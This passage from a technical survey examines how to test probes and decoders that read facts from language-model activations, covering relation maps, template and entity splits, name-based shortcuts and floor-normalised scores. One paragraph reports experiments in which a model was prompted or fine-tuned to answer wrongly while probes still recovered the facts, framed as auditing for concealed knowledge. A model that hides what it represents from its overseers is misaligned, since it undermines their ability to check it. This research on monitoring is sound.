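Hernandez and colleagues fitted a separate linear map for each of 47 relations, using eight entities per relation, and tested it on the remaining entities. They repeated this 24 times with different sets of eight. Their score, faithfulness, is how often the map's top word matches the first word or word piece that the network would produce. In GPT-J, an open model with six billion parameters, faithfulness exceeded 60 per cent for almost half of the relations.

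Each map covers one relation, so the test entities are new to it, and with only eight examples it can memorise little. Hernandez and colleagues also compared their maps with random guessing and with maps applied to the entity's input embedding, before the network had processed the name. The embedding maps did much worse, so word identity doesn't explain the result. For some relations, however, no linear method worked. GPT-J could name the chief executives of 69 companies, but no map gave the same answer as GPT-J more than 6 per cent of the time. A linear decoder's failure is therefore weak evidence that the network doesn't know a fact.

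*Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* fits its maps to many more pairs and compares them with a relation-only baseline that always gives the most common value. Across three models, the maps were right 53 to 55 per cent of the time at the best layer, while the baseline was right 14 to 18 per cent of the time.

Rohweder and colleagues then studied how much an entity-only readout, which never received the relation, could explain. They put each entity's name into the neutral opening "x is known for" and used the network's derivatives to rank the words it was ready to produce. They recorded how highly this ranking placed the network's answer to the real question, such as the capital of a country. Across 28 relations in Olmo-3-7B, the readout's score for each relation had a rank correlation of 0.74 with the faithfulness of the linear map. In six other models, the correlation ranged from 0.43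 to 0.69. Maps seem to work best for facts that the entity's vector already makes prominent, although a correlation can't establish that this is why they work.

Some maps did well without any such prominence, and their relations had few possible answers. The map for universities scored 59 per cent, but the score counts only the first token, and the network's own answer began with "University" for 54 of the 91 people. A relation-only baseline that always answered "University" would have scored the same and appeared to show knowledge. The maps for two relations about years scored 100 per cent at first, because the first token of every year was a blank space. After Rohweder and colleagues corrected this, the maps scored 74 and 79 per cent.

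These scores also come from a weaker split than the original ones. Rohweder and colleagues scored every entity, including the eight in the prompt and the eight used to fit the map. For a relation with 24 countries, those 16 entities are two thirds of the data. They acknowledge that their figures don't establish performance on separate held-out entities.

Their most informative experiment takes the maps apart. A map's output is the sum of a constant, which is the same for every entity, and a term that depends on the entity. The experimenters swapped these terms between related relations and counted how often the result named the right value:

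| Relation | Entities | Whole map | Entity term from the paired relation | Entity term from the neutral opening | Constant alone | Neutral term from a different entity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital | 22 | 12 | 12 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| Largest city | 22 | 12 | 8 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Position in sport | 24 | 19 | 21 | 18 | 7 | 6 |
| Sport | 24 | 22 | 21 | 21 | 6 | 3 |

The constant alone is a relation-only control. It gets no cities right but six or seven athletes, because a few sports and positions are common. The last column is a mismatch test like that of Levy and colleagues, and the scores collapse as they should. The fourth column suggests that the constant carries much of the information about the relation, since the capital map works just as well with the entity term for largest cities. Rohweder and colleagues chose one setting of the maps after looking at earlier results on the same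 athletes and some of the same countries, so the exact counts are probably slightly optimistic. Each country also has its own cities, so the test contains no swapped answers of the Paris and London kind. A decoder could therefore succeed here by just adding up preferences.

*The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models* tests how specific the maps are by applying each one to the entities of every other relation. Most maps worked best on their own relation, but several scored above 70 per cent on another. Maps for the gender associated with an occupation, with a university degree and with a personal characteristic were almost interchangeable, scoring around 65 per cent in any pairing. The paper concludes that the maps mostly extract broad properties, such as gender or country, rather than particular relations. Some overlaps were unrelated to meaning. For example,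 the map for a word's first letter also worked on superlatives, probably because "largest" and "large" begin with the same letter. Such cross-tests can find near-duplicate relations that a designer would miss by reading their names.

The same paper trains one compact network to produce the maps for all relations. On entity–value pairs held out from 79 relations, the network averaged 42 per cent, compared with 30 per cent for always guessing the most common value. It beat that baseline on 49 relations, tied on eight and did worse on 22. The paper also held out 20 whole relations, and the network beat the baseline on 15 of them. But it succeeded only on relations so close to a training relation that their maps were practically interchangeable.

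On arithmetic relations such as "number plus 6", the network averaged 96 per cent on held-out relations. The full set includes every addition from 0 to 19, so most held-out relations had close neighbours in training. When the experimenters replaced the vectors describing the relations with random ones, the network could still memorise its training pairs, but its accuracy on held-out pairs fell sharply. It had been using the similarity between relations to infer the held-out answers, which is legitimate in arithmetic. In a test of what a target network knows, the same ability would let a decoder infer a held-out fact from a related one.

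## Testing on new templates and unfamiliar prompts

A decoder can work on new people and new combinations but fail on kinds of sentence that were not in its training data. This is a problem for audits, because an auditor seldom chooses the text that a network reads. A template-disjoint split is meant to test for this failure by keeping some wordings out of the training data, but it is easy to build one that fails to do so.

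### How a decoder comes to depend on wording

Some decoders depend on a word's position in the text. In *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models* (2021), each text opens by describing a row of beakers ("the first beaker has", then an amount and a colour), and each description takes exactly eight tokens. To predict the final state of beaker b, the probe averages the activations over that beaker's opening description, from token 8b − 8 to token 8b − 1. Adding an eight-token sentence at the start would make the probe use the first beaker's description to predict the second beaker's state.

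Reading the last token of the text is just as fragile. In "I met Mohammad Aziz" that token is part of the name, but in "I met Mohammad Aziz yesterday." it is the full stop. The usual fix is to find the name and read its last token. But most language models process text from left to right, so a token's activations depend only on that token and the ones before it. "Mohammad Aziz lives next door" and "Mohammad Aziz called yesterday" therefore produce the same vector at "Aziz", and training on one and testing on the other only repeats the training data. A new template has to change the text before the name if the decoder reads the name's last token.

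Activations also contain some information about a token's position in the text, so a decoder can use length as a cue if longer prompts tend to have different answers. In *Gradient descent finds parametric manifolds*, Ransome trained probes to recover a person's index among the people in a prompt. In many of the experiments, Ransome added random padding before and within the prompts to break the link between index and token position.

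The template itself becomes a cue if it goes mostly with one answer. Suppose the decoder trains on 160 people, one row each, and half of them like cricket and half like skiing:

| Template | Cricket | Skiing |
|---|---|---|
| My name is x | 72 | 8 |
| I met x | 8 | 72 |

A decoder that outputs "cricket" for the first template and "skiing" for the second is right for 144 of the 160 people, or 90 per cent, without using their names. It also scores about 90 per cent on 40 new people whose rows have the same imbalance, so an entity-disjoint split doesn't reveal that it ignores the names. If every test person appears in both templates, its score falls to 50 per cent.

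The remedy is to use every template equally often with every answer. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026) does this with 340 contexts, such as a sentence saying that someone works in a given profession. Each context occurs once with a word from one group and once with its counterpart, such as "man" and "woman", so the context can't predict the label. Filtering can undo this balance. Hernandez and colleagues sensibly keep only facts that the network completes correctly, but if it completes the facts about cricket fans correctly mainly under one template and those about skiers mainly under another, the filter will produce a table like the one above. After filtering, the experimenter should count how often each template occurs with each answer.

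### A ladder of prompts

New wordings range from a near-copy of the training sentence to a text that is hardly about the person at all:

| Test | Example, after training on "I met Mohammad Aziz" | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | "I ran into Mohammad Aziz" | Dependence on exact words |
| Withheld template family | "Passenger: Mohammad Aziz", with no lists or forms in training | Dependence on a type of sentence |
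| Running text | A paragraph from a story about him | Varied length and position, and other people close by |
| Another language or script | The same sentence in Spanish, or his name in another alphabet | New tokens, even for the name |
| Passing mention | "The bus was late, so Maria missed Mohammad Aziz's speech" | Whether the network retrieves the fact when nothing calls for it |

The people and facts should stay the same as the prompts change, so that a fall in the score can only come from the prompt. *How well do truth probes generalise?* instead tests probes across 18 datasets. For example, it trains a probe to tell business news from sports news and tests it on whether one number is larger than another. This suits a search for a general signal of truth, but the subject and the wording change together, so we can't tell which of them caused a failure.

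A paraphrase that seems minor to a reader can change the target network's answers a lot. In *Same Entity, Different Script*, Gopal, Pravin and colleagues (2026) asked the language model Qwen2.5-7B in Marathi whether two names belong to one person. With the names in Latin letters, the model accepted 43.9 per cent of the true pairs when asked whether they were the same person, but only 9.8 per cent when asked whether one was another name for the other.

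Withholding a whole family of templates keeps near-copies of the training templates out of the test set, much as a group holdout removes an entity's closest neighbours. Ma, Luo and colleagues (2026) use this design in *Hidden APIs in Language Models* to study whether several later computations in a network draw on one internal state. They pair each of six template families with each of four pools of entities and relations, so the pool can't be inferred from the template. They withhold two of the families, which account for eight of the 24 combinations. Performance fell least on new operations, more on new combinations of operations and new templates, and most on a new kind of task.

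Ma and colleagues also replaced the entities' symbols with random ones. Probes that relied on surface form fell from about 76–88 per cent to 25–34 per cent, close to the floor. Testing on new templates alone might not have revealed this dependence, because a name looks the same in every template. The replacement works in their tasks because the prompt supplies the facts. It wouldn't work for facts that a network learned in training, since a network can't retrieve what it learned about Mohammad Aziz from a random string.

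Running text may also give the answer away. If a story mentions Aziz's cricket bat, the decoder can infer his sport from that mention, even if the network never learned it from his biographies. The experimenter should search each passage for the value and obvious hints to it. Passing mentions of Aziz are less likely to contain such hints, but the network may never retrieve his sport when nothing in the text calls for it. A low score on passing mentions can still be useful to an auditor, because it suggests that a decoder monitoring ordinary text would miss facts the network isn't using.

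### New entities and new contexts in RAVEL

Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *RAVEL*, built a benchmark that holds out entities in one setting and templates in another. It covers five types of entity:

| Entity type | Attributes | Entities | Templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| City | Country, language, latitude, longitude, time zone, continent | 3,552 | 150 |
| Nobel laureate | Award year, birth year, country of birth, field, gender | 928 | 100 |
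| Verb | Definition, past tense, pronunciation, singular | 986 | 60 |
| Physical object | Biological category, colour, size, texture | 563 | 60 |
| Occupation | Duty, gender bias, industry, work location | 799 | 50 |

Some templates are plain sentences, such as "Paris is in the continent of", and others are JSON entries. Other prompts are Wikipedia sentences that mention an entity without asking about any of its attributes.

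RAVEL compares methods for finding the part of an activation that carries one attribute. It tests each method by copying that part from one prompt's activation into another's. If a method has found the part for "continent", copying it from a prompt about Tokyo into one about Paris should make the network answer "Asia" when asked for the continent of Paris, but still "French" when asked for the language. The score averages the success rates on these two requirements.

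In the Entity setting, half of the entities are for training and a quarter each for validation and testing, with the same templates throughout. The Context setting divides each attribute's templates in the same proportions and uses the same entities throughout. The network was Llama2-7B, and five of the eight methods scored as follows:

| Method | New entities | New templates |
|---|---|---|
| Swap the whole activation | 40.5 | 39.5 |
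| Sparse autoencoder, which learns features without attribute labels | 48.6 | 46.8 |
| Linear probe trained to find and remove an attribute | 48.8 | 50.9 |
| DAS, which learns directions whose swap changes the attribute | 56.5 | 57.3 |
| Multi-task DAS, which also learns to leave other attributes alone | 60.1 | 65.6 |

For seven of the eight methods, the two scores are within 2.5 points of each other. Some of that difference is unrelated to generalisation, because swapping the whole activation involves no fitted features and still scores a point higher on one test set than on the other. The table gives no score for familiar entities in familiar templates, so it can't show how much either change lowers the scores. Huang and colleagues report each method's best test score over all layers, which probably makes every figure slightly too high.

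Multi-task DAS is the exception, with a 5.5-point advantage on new templates. Its additional training objective improved on ordinary DAS by 8.3 points on new templates but only 3.6 on new entities. This may be because every test entity in the Context setting also occurs in training, so a method with more supervision can adapt to those entities. A third setting with both new entities and new templates would help test this.

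### From templates to stories and translations

In *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*, Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024) trained probes on one rigid template and tested them on much freer text. Each text describes two people and gives a country, a food and an occupation for each. They drew the names and attributes at random from closed lists of 60 names, 16 countries, 41 foods and 14 occupations, and made 512 texts by filling in six short sentences such as "[name] lives in [country]". GPT-3.5-turbo then rewrote the texts as one-paragraph stories and translated the stories into Spanish.

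The target network was Tulu-2-13B, a version of Llama 2 trained to follow instructions. For each of the four lists, a linear probe classifies every token at layer 20 of 40 as one of the list's values or as none of them. A second step assigns each value to one of the two people by comparing activations along 50 directions in which a name and its values should be similar. When Feng and colleagues used 50 random directions instead, the share of template texts with all six facts right fell from 97 per cent to zero.

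They also asked the network about each fact directly. The overlap in the table is the number of facts that appear in both the output and the truth, divided by the number that appear in either:

| | Template | Story | Spanish story |
|---|---|---|---|
| All six facts right, network asked directly | 100% | 93% | 40% |
| All six facts right, probes | 97% | 55% | 26% |
| Overlap, network asked directly | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.78 |
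| Overlap, probes | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.78 |
| Name probe | 99% | 99% | 92% |
| Country probe | 99% | 92% | 88% |
| Occupation probe | 100% | 88% | 74% |
| Food probe | 100% | 85% | 58% |

The name probe lost little, probably because names stay the same in Spanish while the words for foods change. If the four probes erred independently, all of them would be right in 68 per cent of the stories and 35 per cent of the Spanish versions. Complete answers were right in only 55 and 26 per cent, so some of the errors probably come from attaching a value to the wrong person. The template always mentions the first person's food before the second's, so a decoder could learn to match people with values by their order. Feng and colleagues found that their 50 directions partly capture this order. In a separate test of gender bias, they swapped two sentences in half of the texts so that order couldn't give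 the answer.

The experimenters used the new wordings in one part of the probes' construction. Each probe has a threshold below which it outputs nothing, and they chose these thresholds using validation stories and translations. The threshold is only one number per probe, but it affects whether the probe detects any value in freer text.

These texts also state every fact being tested. A probe can find "Peru" in the activations because the word is in the input, so the results show how decoding stated facts transfers to new wording but provide little evidence about facts stored in the network's weights.

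### From Latin letters to Devanagari

Writing a name in a new script changes its tokens. In Qwen's vocabulary, the names that Gopal and colleagues used average 5.7 tokens in Latin letters and 16.5 in Devanagari, the script of Hindi and Marathi. They collected two attested names, such as a birth name and a pseudonym, for each of 601 people, in both scripts. For each person, they also made a different-person question by pairing names from two people, who nearly always share an occupation.

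Gopal and colleagues trained linear probes to classify a question as "same" or "different". They used only questions with both names in Latin letters for training, then tested the probes on questions about 120 people with both names in Devanagari. The Marathi question stayed the same, so only the script of the names changed. A probe applied at the question mark reached a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracies on same-person and different-person questions) of 92.5 per cent.

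By itself, this is weak evidence that the probe decoded anything about the people, because a classifier given only five measures of how similar the two names are as strings reached 93.3 per cent. Gopal and colleagues then rebuilt the different-person questions with more similar names and refitted both classifiers. The probe scored 90.8 per cent and the string classifier 79.6 per cent. The probe therefore used something beyond those five measures, although only 25 of the 120 test items could be closely matched on similarity. The remaining signal could include finer spelling patterns or how familiar a name is.

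The split also had a leak like the one in ScientistQA, where a test scientist could appear in training as a wrong option. Gopal and colleagues divided the 601 people into training, validation and test sets, but chose the second person in each different-person question from all 601. For 100 of the 120 test people, the second person came from another set, and in 76 of those cases it was the training set.

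Gopal and colleagues checked whether this overlap affected accuracy and conclude that it had no measurable effect. With Marathi questions, accuracy on different-person questions was 99.1 per cent when the distractor came from training and 100 per cent when it was also held out. With English questions, it was 100 per cent in both cases. But these figures appear to measure the network's own accuracy, not the probe's, because the matching figures for same-person questions are 8.3 and 3.4 per cent, close to the network's overall 8.5 per cent and far from the probe's 86.7. Since Qwen never trained on the split, its answers can't show whether the probe remembered a distractor.

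The probe's published scores are better evidence, and they show that the leak can't have raised its score by much. The probe's balanced accuracy was 92.5 per cent and its accuracy on same-person questions was 86.7 per cent, which implies 98.3 per cent on different-person questions, or two errors in 120. Even if both errors fell among the 44 questions whose distractor wasn't in training, the probe got 42 of those right. The rebuilt questions have different distractors, so they would need their own check.

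### Finding out whether the decoder or the network failed

When a decoder fails on a new wording, the target network may not have retrieved the fact under that wording. The experimenter can check this by adding "He comes from" after "I met Mohammad Aziz" and seeing whether the network completes the text with "Pakistan". The added words come after the name, so they don't change the vector at the name. They shouldn't repeat the name, because the network could then retrieve the fact at the second mention.

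Yes-or-no questions need more care. Gopal and colleagues asked each question twice, once with A meaning yes and once with B, so that a preference for one letter wouldn't be mistaken for knowledge. On the Devanagari names, Qwen nearly always answered no to the Marathi questions, so its balanced accuracy was only 52.5 per cent. Its scores for "yes" and "no" separated the pairs much better than its answers did. When the researchers added one constant, chosen on validation data, to the difference between those scores, balanced accuracy rose to 87.9 per cent.

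The experimenter should then score the decoder separately on the facts that the network gets right under the new wording and those it gets wrong. If the network is right and the decoder is wrong, the decoder may not transfer to the new wording, or it may be reading a token that doesn't carry the fact. Training a second decoder on the new wording, using people who aren't in the test set, helps to distinguish these explanations. If the second decoder succeeds on the test people, the vectors contain the fact and the first decoder didn't transfer. If it also fails, the fact is probably at another token or layer, or in a form that this kind of decoder can't read.

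In Feng and colleagues' results, the network gave all six facts correctly for 93 per cent of the stories, so most of the probes' failures there were due to the probes, not the network. But for the Spanish stories, the network got all the facts right only 40 per cent of the time, and its overlap with the truth was no better than the probes'. Some facts may also have been lost in translation, which would lower the scores of both the network and the probes.

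A wrong answer from the network is harder to interpret, because a network can represent a fact without outputting it. When Feng and colleagues put "Always answer the opposite." in front of the template texts, the share of texts with all six facts right fell from 100 to 7 per cent for direct questions but stayed at 98 per cent for the probes. They also fine-tuned the network to answer wrongly about Spanish texts. Its direct answers then had no overlap with the truth, while the overlap for the probes fell only from 0.78 to 0.68, even though the probes had been fitted to the original network. Verbalizers have the same mismatch when they are used on fine-tuned networks.

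In these tests, a decoder is right where the network's answer is wrong. An auditor looking for concealed knowledge hopes to see this result, but a decoder that guesses from a surface cue also produces it. Feng and colleagues could rule out guesses from names because they paired people with values at random.

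## Surface cues that survive a clean split

Most decoder tests use real facts, such as people's countries, which are not randomly assigned. A name that is new to the decoder can still share an ending, words or a family with names in training, and any of these may predict the answer. No way of splitting the rows removes a cue that is present throughout the dataset, so the experimenter has to measure how well a decoder could do with the cue alone.

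### Guessing a country from the end of a surname

Suppose a decoder has to give the country of real people from Armenia, Finland and Poland. It trains on 50 people from each country and is tested on ten others from each, and nobody in the test set shares a surname with anyone in training. The training surnames end like this:

| Surname ending | Armenia | Finland | Poland |
|---|---|---|---|
| -yan | 45 | 0 | 0 |
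| -nen | 0 | 35 | 0 |
| -ski or -ska | 0 | 0 | 25 |
| Anything else | 5 | 15 | 25 |

A decoder can learn from these rows to answer "Armenia" for surnames ending in -yan, "Finland" for those ending in -nen and "Poland" for all others. If the test surnames have the same mix of endings, this rule is right for nine of the ten Armenians, seven of the ten Finns and all ten Poles. The decoder would then score 26 out of 30, or 87 per cent, on people it has never encountered.

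Anahit Petrosyan is in the test set. Her surname isn't in the training set, but Sargsyan and Hakobyan, which share its ending, are. The ending is easy to find in the activations because a network's tokenizer often splits a long surname into pieces, and the last piece may be little more than "yan". Decoders commonly read the vector at that last token. A network with no information about Anahit Petrosyan would represent the ending just as well.

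Now suppose that a decoder gets 28 of the 30 people right, only two more than the rule does. The evidence comes from only four of the 30, the people the rule gets wrong, such as a Finn with the Swedish surname Lindqvist, whom it places in Poland.

### Facts that names give away

Researchers who tested language models by asking them questions encountered this problem before the current work on decoders. Their main benchmark was LAMA (Petroni et al., 2019), which turns facts into sentences with a blank, such as "The native language of Jean Marais is ___", and measures how often a model fills the blank correctly.

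*E-BERT* (Poerner, Waltinger and Schütze, 2019) reports that the model BERT correctly answers "French" for the actor Jean Marais, but answers "Italian" for Daniel Ceccaldi, a French actor with an Italian-sounding name, and "English" for Annick Alane, who is also French. Jean is a typical French name, so the correct answer about Marais is weak evidence that BERT knows anything about him.

To measure the effect, they deleted facts that could be guessed from names. They first removed every fact whose answer appears inside the entity's name, as "Fiat" does in "Fiat Multipla". This removed 12 per cent of all facts and 81 per cent of those about manufacturers. For facts about people, they then used BERT to predict which language, city or country each part of the person's name is common in, and deleted the fact if the correct answer was among the top three predictions for any part. This removed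 58 per cent of the facts about native language and 56 per cent of those about nationality.

The smaller version of BERT answered 29.2 per cent of the original questions correctly, 22.3 per cent after the first filter and 20.2 per cent after both. In the same paper, Poerner and colleagues replaced each name with a single vector for that entity, computed from Wikipedia, and filtering then lowered accuracy only from 29.1 to 28.2 per cent. The remaining questions were therefore hard mainly for a model that had to work from the name. The deleted questions might also have been easier in other ways, but this is unlikely to explain much of BERT's drop.

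Later models had the same weakness. *A Survey on Knowledge-Enhanced Pre-trained Language Models* (2022) gives results for six models given extra factual knowledge, and all six scored 6 to 9 points lower on the filtered version of LAMA's Wikidata facts than on the original.

These filters delete facts that the network may really know, so the score on the remaining facts doesn't estimate how much the network knows overall. The second filter also depends on BERT's own associations, so a different network would need its own filter.

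Some surface cues survive both kinds of split. Siblings usually share a surname and a country, and an entity-disjoint split can put one in the training set and another in the test set. Books in a series raise the same problem because they share an author and often several title words. The names of large cities appear often in text and tend to break into fewer tokens, so a decoder could predict population partly from the number of tokens.

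### Prompts that learn the answers

By 2021, researchers wrote only some of their LAMA questions by hand. For others, they searched for the wording that got the most correct answers on a separate set of training facts. None of these facts occurred in LAMA, so researchers mostly assumed that they would reveal nothing about LAMA's answers, just as learning where Dante was born should reveal nothing about where John Donne was born.

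Zhong, Friedman and Chen (2021), in *Factual Probing Is [MASK]*, tested this assumption with two classifiers that contain no language model. One always gives the most common answer for the relation in the training facts. The other is a naive Bayes classifier, which also counts which words in a name go with which answers:

| Relation | Most common answer | Naive Bayes on the name |
|---|---|---|
| All relations | 17.3% | 24.6% |
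| Capital and capital of | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| Manufacturer | 8.9% | 62.0% |
| Member of | 2.2% | 59.6% |

The second classifier learns that BMW makes the BMW M Coupe, and that anything with "football" in its name probably belongs to FIFA. For capital cities, the names contain almost no such cues. A single floor for the whole dataset would hide this difference, so the experimenter should calculate one for each relation.

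Skewed answer distributions help even a decoder that ignores names. In LAMA, the answer is "Antarctica" for 72 per cent of the facts about continents and "French" for 60 per cent of those about native language.

Zhong and colleagues then tested whether an optimised prompt can exploit such patterns. Their method, OptiPrompt, replaces the words of the question with vectors and adjusts them on the training facts while the language model stays fixed. Its smallest version learns five vectors of 768 numbers each for every relation. The learned vectors have the same role here as the weights of a small decoder.

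The most direct check was to optimise the prompt for a network with the same design as BERT but random weights. Such a network stores no facts, so every correct answer must come from the data used to optimise the prompt. OptiPrompt still got 19.9 per cent right, compared with 50.8 per cent for the real BERT on the same test. Nearly all its correct answers on the random network were the most common answer for their relation.

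A random network is a lenient control, though. AutoPrompt, an earlier method that searches for trigger words, got nothing right on the random network. On the trained BERT, it found prompts for six relations that produced the most common training answer more than 95 per cent of the time. One of them, a meaningless string that included "explorers voting municipal", led BERT to answer "bishop" for every person in the test. AutoPrompt could exploit the skew in the answers only through a trained network, so the random-network control missed it.

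To see which facts the better prompts had gained, Zhong and colleagues divided LAMA into 10,546 easy facts and 23,493 hard ones. A fact was easy if any of three models without prior knowledge could predict it from the training data. These were the naive Bayes classifier and two versions of BERT that had lost some or all of their trained weights before fine-tuning. The percentages of correct answers were:

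| Prompt | All facts | Easy facts | Hard facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by hand | 31.1 | 41.5 | 24.3 |
| Mined and paraphrased (LPAQA) | 34.1 | 47.0 | 25.6 |
| Trigger words (AutoPrompt) | 42.2 | 68.2 | 26.7 |
| Learned vectors (OptiPrompt) | 48.6 | 75.6 | 33.0 |

AutoPrompt gained 27 points over the handwritten prompts on the easy facts and only 2 on the hard ones, so most of its gain probably came from learning the answers rather than drawing out knowledge. OptiPrompt gained 34 points on the easy facts and 9 on the hard ones, so it seems to have both learned answers and drawn out knowledge.

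The division into easy and hard facts can't establish whether BERT knows a particular fact. BERT may know an easy fact, and Zhong and colleagues warn that some other pattern in the training data might predict a hard one. An optimised prompt may also work better for an innocent reason. *Give Me the Facts!* (2023), a survey of factual probing, points out that such a prompt may simply resemble the text the model learned from.

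### Floor, ceiling and normalised score

Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, turns this kind of comparison into a scale. The floor is the best score that anyone could reach from a restricted set of information, such as the spelling of a name. The ceiling is the best score that anyone could reach from the network's full input. The gap between them is the headroom, and the normalised score is the share of it that the probe recovers:

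U = (score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

A probe with an R² of 0.60, a floor of 0.50 and a ceiling of 0.90 scores 0.10 above the floor, out of a possible 0.40, so its U is 0.25. With a floor of 0.10 and a ceiling of 0.65, the same R² would give a U of 0.91. U is zero for a probe that only matches the floor and negative for one that falls below it.

The ceiling matters because a score can fall when the data become less informative, even if the network does its job as well as before. Garg trained small networks to combine the results of several studies, a task in which both reference points can be calculated exactly. On noisier data, a probe's R² fell from 0.64 to 0.40, but the ceiling also fell, from 0.82 to 0.47. The normalised score went from 0.78 to 0.82, so the network was recovering about the same share of what the data contained.

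The floor needs a looser definition for facts about the world, because a name usually identifies one person. With a complete lookup table, like the one in Pimentel and colleagues' argument, the floor would equal the ceiling. For published probes of language models, Garg defines the floor as what ordinary decoders can learn from the text using only the probe's own training rows. The headroom then measures what the network adds through knowledge or computation.

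In these cases the ceiling is set to 1, which is exact for one board game and an assumption for the rest. If the true ceiling is lower, a positive U is too low. Using 1 is better justified when the experimenter keeps only the facts that the target network recalls correctly.

Garg finds each floor by fitting four decoders to features of the text: a linear one, two based on decision trees and a small neural network. The floor comes from the decoder that does best on validation data. This doesn't require access to the language model, so anyone can calculate a floor for a published result if its inputs, labels and split are public.

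### Places and dates

For Gurnee and Tegmark's six datasets, the features were counts of every sequence of two to four characters in the text that the network received. The floors and the published scores for two sizes of Llama-2 were:

| Dataset | Floor from spelling | R² of 7B probe | U for 7B | R² of 70B probe | U for 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World places | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.70 | 0.91 | 0.77 |
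| US places | 0.46 | 0.80 | 0.63 | 0.86 | 0.75 |
| New York City places | 0.33 | 0.22 | −0.17 | 0.36 | 0.04 |
| Historical figures | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.46 | 0.83 | 0.58 |
| Songs, films and books | 0.16 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.89 | 0.86 |
| News headlines | 0.45 | 0.56 | 0.21 | 0.75 | 0.54 |

Spelling alone accounts for about two thirds of the raw score on world places, and does at least as well as the static word vectors that Barenholtz tried. Some US names contain part of the answer, as in "Iowa's Dallas County". The probes still close most of the gap between the spelling score and a perfect score on both datasets, so Llama-2 must provide information that these decoders couldn't learn from spelling.

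A high normalised score rules out only the shortcuts included in the floor, so a decoder could still earn one by recovering nothing more than the country. Barenholtz's group oracle reached an R² of about 0.96 from the country alone, which would be a U of about 0.90, higher than either Llama-2 model gets.

The results are weakest for New York City. The 7B model's R² of 0.22 is below the floor of 0.33, and the 70B model's 0.36 is within the floor's 95 per cent interval (0.29 to 0.37). Names of places in the city often include a borough or a number, and either can hint at a location. Gurnee and Tegmark had suggested that larger models might form a map of the city, because the largest model did best. Garg replies that larger models may just make better use of the same hints, which also fits the near-chance results on held-out boroughs.

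But a score below the floor doesn't show that the 7B model lacks a map, because a linear probe could miss both the map and the hints in the name. The published probes are linear and use a single vector, while the floor comes from the best of four decoders given the whole name.

The dataset of songs, films and books has the lowest floor, 0.16 (interval 0.05 to 0.28), and the highest normalised scores. Each text is a creator's name followed by a title, and the split holds out whole creators. A decoder that learns when one musician was active can't apply that to anyone in the test set, which may be why spelling helps so little. This explanation is uncertain because the New York split also keeps related locations together, yet its floor is higher. Garg suggests that borough names and numbers recur across unrelated buildings in a way that creators' names don't. Recalculating the floor after splitting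 the same works at random would test whether holding out creators lowers it.

### A board game, true statements and users

In Othello, a player who places a disc flips any of the opponent's discs that it traps in a line. In 2022, Li, Hopkins and others trained a network called Othello-GPT on lists of moves and reported that probes could read the state of the board from its activations. Garg's baseline for this claim predicts each square from who placed a disc there and how many moves ago, without working out the flips. It gets 80 per cent of squares right, against 46 per cent by chance.

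A linear probe that labels each square black, white or empty gets 74 per cent, which is below the floor. A nonlinear probe gets 89 per cent and recovers 45 per cent of the headroom. When the labels are instead "mine", "theirs" and "empty", from the point of view of the player about to move, the floor is 81 per cent and a linear probe reaches 99. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg introduced this encoding in 2023. So the network does track the flips. The first linear probe failed because turning "mine" into "black" requires combining the square with whose turn it is, which a linear probe can't do.

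The strength of the evidence that a language model represents truth depends heavily on the dataset. Marks and Tegmark reported in 2023 that language models separate true statements from false ones along a single direction. For most of their datasets, a classifier that sees only the wording does little better than guessing. The exceptions are datasets that compare two numbers, as in "Ninety-one is larger than fifty-two", where such a classifier is 97 to 99 per cent accurate. A statement of this form that begins with a high number is usually true, so a probe trained and tested on these sentences provides very little evidence that the model represents truth.

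Training on one dataset and testing on another is more revealing. Garg trained the text classifier on the same source dataset as each published probe:

| Training statements | Test statements | Floor from wording | Llama-2-13B probe | Llama-2-70B probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger than, smaller than | Spanish–English translations | 0.49 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Cities, and the same negated | Negated translations | 0.50 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
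| Cities | The same negated | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.37 |
| Larger than | Smaller than | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.55 |

In the first two rows, the wording is no help and the probes are almost perfect, which is good evidence that they use something beyond the text. In the last row, the cue reverses: a high first number makes "larger than" true and "smaller than" false, so a classifier that relies on it gets everything wrong. The 13B probe does nearly as badly, which suggests that it had learned the size of the numbers rather than the truth of the statement. Garg doesn't normalise the scores in the last two rows, because a floor far below chance no longer measures how much information the text provides.

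The fourth claim concerns the people who talk to a chatbot. Chen and others (2024) trained probes to read a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from the activations of Llama-2-Chat. One set of probes reads the activations after a prompt that asks about the user, and another reads them at the end of the user's own message:

| Attribute | Floor from wording | Probe after a prompt about the user | Probe at the end of the message | Floor when the text source changes |
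|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.88 |
| Gender | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.76 |
| Education | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.93 | – |
| Socioeconomic status | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.90 |

None of the probes clearly outperforms the classifier that uses only the conversations' wording. Two language models wrote these conversations while playing users with a given attribute, so the text was bound to reveal that attribute. The last column shows the classifier's scores when it was trained on one model's conversations and tested on the other's. These scores are lower, which suggests that the classifier had partly learned the first model's style. Garg concludes that we can't tell from the published accuracies whether Llama-2-Chat has a model of its user.

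The normalised score is of little use here because a floor of 0.97 leaves almost no room for improvement, and a probe only 1 point below the floor gets a U of about −0.24. Comparing the raw scores is better in such cases.

### What an estimated floor can miss

The floor is defined as the best score anyone could achieve using the cues alone, but the floor reported in a table is only the best score that particular decoders achieved with particular features. If the features omit a cue, or the decoders fail to learn it, the probe's advantage over the floor looks larger than it is.

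Othello shows how much the choice of features matters, because Garg calculated three floors for the same nonlinear probe. The first set of features contains only the move number and the position of the square. The second adds whether one of the last four moves was on that square, and the third adds the full record of who placed a disc where:

| Features | Floor | U for the same probe |
|---|---|---|
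| Move number and position | 0.62 | 0.72 |
| Also the last few moves | 0.66 | 0.68 |
| Also every placement | 0.80 | 0.45 |

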